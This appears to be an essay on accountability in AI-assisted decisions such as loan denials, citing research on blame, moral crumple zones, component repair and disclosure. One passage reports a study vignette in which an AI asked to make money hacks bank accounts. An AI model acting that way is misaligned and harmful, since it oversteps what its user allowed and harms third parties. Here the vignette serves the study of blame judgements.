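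| AI screens and a human decides, compared with AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human re-examines rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

A company that falsely claims human involvement is therefore misleading applicants about something they value as much as a large cut in errors. But respondents liked the screening system almost as much as the one in which a human decides every case. Some may not have noticed that an applicant who fails the screening never reaches the human.

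### What a forum can do with the answer

Applicants who know why they failed can appeal, if the system allows it. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued appeals no more at an error rate of 30% than at 10%. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were more common. They apparently value the right to challenge a decision partly for its own sake, although they weren't told how often appeals succeeded.

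Disclosure can also influence an organisation even when few recipients act on it. Bovens describes how school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents changed schools or complained because of the reports, but principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. A lender might react similarly if it had to publish how many denials each component caused. A private letter to one applicant puts much less pressure on the lender.

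Nobody has shown that component-level disclosure works this way in AI systems. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects.

An operator can repair the component that an attribution names, but another repair may be more useful. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied an image-captioning system. A visual detector listed words that fitted the image, a language model turned them into possible captions without seeing the image, and a reranker chose the best caption. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the new captions for 1,000 images.

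| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most. Improving the reranker helped more, because it could often select a good caption from those the earlier components had produced. Its benefit was still limited, because for 19.2% of images most workers found no good caption among the top ten.

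Some corrections made captions worse. For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the list corrected, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues explain that designers may tune a later component to suppress an earlier one's mistakes, so removing those mistakes can cause new failures.

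The same could happen at the lender. Suppose reviewers have learned that the bankruptcy rule often mistakes applicants with common names for other people, so they routinely overturn its denials. If the lender fixes the matching without telling the reviewers, they will start overturning correct denials. After a repair, the lender should replay whole cases through every later step and check that the reviewers' habits still make sense.

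### From the component to someone who must answer

A rule or a model can't be the actor in Bovens's definition, because it can't face consequences. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose written reasons auditors can examine. They accept that a model may invent those reasons after the decision, but argue that a forum judges the explanation it receives. However, a model, unlike a person, can't lose a job or a court case for giving a false explanation, so its reasons can at best be evidence for a forum that is questioning someone else.

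People often blame an AI for harm, at least when it clearly chose to cause it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which the AI did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame and causality.

When it is unclear who caused a team's mistake, people tend to blame a human member more if the other member is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a mistake by a two-member bank lending team, such as discriminating against applicants, with nothing to show which member had caused it. They assigned a human team member 7–14 more points of responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other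 member was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when they imagined being that team member themselves.

Participants saw the AI as having less autonomy, which helped explain the difference. The studies used imagined cases, and Nyilasy and colleagues hadn't registered their plans in advance. They also didn't test whether the extra blame disappears once people learn which member made the mistake, which an advocate of disclosure would most want to know.

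Learning that the AI was at fault could create a different problem, because someone else has to bear its share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide the fault. Among those who passed the attention checks, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

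Three participants gave the same first answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, but then moved the AI's share to different parties:

| | Victim | Company deploying the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

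Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B raised everyone's share roughly in proportion, and participant C reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. In 26 of 95 answers, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

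Many US courts reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault, so participant C's second answer would cost this victim another 15% of the loss. A disclosure that names only "the AI" could therefore hurt the person it is meant to help, so it should also name the organisation that chose to use the system.

### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined high-profile accidents involving automated systems and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

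The loan reviewer is in this position. Under the but-for test, the reviewer made the difference to the denial, so the statement "a reviewer confirmed this decision" is true. But that statement would also direct the applicant's anger at someone who never saw the credit file.

Leaving the reviewer out would be false, so it is better to disclose what the reviewer saw and could change. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that having a choice affects how responsible reviewers feel. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, and software limited each person to six, four, two or one selectable action. Those with only one felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, while the other three groups didn't differ significantly.

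A designer who sees that result might be tempted to add a second, useless button so that reviewers feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. A lender does something very similar when it gives its reviewers an "overturn" button but no credit file.

### The component as scapegoat

An organisation can also use an accurate attribution to excuse itself. A lender that says "the algorithm refused you" implies that none of its staff were involved, although the lender chose the rule, the cutoff and the information on the reviewer's screen.

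One reply is that the deploying organisation should be accountable for a decision, whichever part of the system made it. Bovens calls this corporate accountability and notes that those holding the organisation to account then don't have to establish what each official did. US injury law already makes employers answer for their employees in this way. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for making one defendant liable for all the damages. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, a company could not reduce its liability by shifting blame from its managers to its model.

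Strict product liability offers another route, because a victim doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless. The EU will apply it to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The traditional justification is that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. Nguyen and colleagues set out these arguments without fully endorsing them, and note that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

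These rules concern compensation for harm and wouldn't automatically cover a refused loan, but the same reasoning applies. It also applies to failures for which no single component is responsible, such as those caused by diffusion of responsibility in a team of AI agents. The applicant shouldn't have to find the responsible engineer before anyone will reconsider the decision.

Under this approach, the lender still needs attribution to prevent the next false match and to recover costs from a supplier. In some discrimination cases, Colorado's new law divides fault between developers and deployers, which requires evidence of what each contributed. The lender can settle that division with its supplier after it has put things right for the applicant.

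### The price of honesty

Honest disclosure can reduce trust in an organisation. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Participants consistently trusted people less after learning that those people had used AI.

Workers can lose professional credit too. Ye discusses a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but often hid this from colleagues, who might have thought them lazy. The newsrooms therefore couldn't develop shared rules about which uses were acceptable. A detailed trace could worsen this problem if managers treat it as a measure of how little someone worked.

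Other results are more favourable to disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an experiment on research abstracts in which readers speculated about the text's origin when nothing was disclosed. Disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trustworthiness. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) tested no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed disclosure on 40 news readers. They concluded that only some disclosures reduce trust, and that readers' wish for transparency can conflict with their trust in the article.

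Lower trust can be the right result of disclosure, for example when applicants learn that a lender's reviewers confirm denials without reading the files. Staying silent is also risky. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, people lose even more trust when someone else exposes the use of AI, and Anthropic reversed its policy of hiding a safeguard in Fable 5 within days of being criticized for it. Requiring every lender to disclose would at least stop honest lenders from losing customers to those that say nothing.

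The remaining objection is that details help people game the system. How serious this is depends on who receives the details. Bovens observes that organisations answer to many forums, each of which wants different information. A refused customer might learn only that a security check stopped the application and how to ask for a person, while the regulator receives the rule, its threshold and the trace. This arrangement is a poor one for ordinary credit rules because the customer has to depend on the regulator to look. Disclosing those rules can also lead customers to do what the lender wants, such as paying down a card after learning that high balances lowered their score.

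### Giving each judgement an owner

In September 2026, Ye proposed checkpoints based on the judgements that people must be able to defend. They don't require a record of every prompt or revision. In peer review, a named person would have to take responsibility for the assessment of a paper's novelty and weaknesses and for the final recommendation. A reviewer who used AI only to polish the wording could disclose that separately, since it raises a much smaller concern.

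The lender would need owners for judgements including the cutoff of 640, the decision to refuse everyone with a bankruptcy, and the conclusion that this bankruptcy belongs to this applicant. Nobody there owned the last one, and a manager trying to name its owner would have noticed that before the software refused anyone.

Ye's short position paper doesn't test the idea. A lender could defeat it by naming its most junior reviewer as the owner of every denial, which would turn the checkpoint into another moral crumple zone. Like any reviewer, an owner needs the evidence, time and authority to do the job. Ye also asks for ways to disclose AI use without immediate punishment and for procedures to correct mistakes, because an owner who expects to be fired over a false match has a strong reason not to report one.
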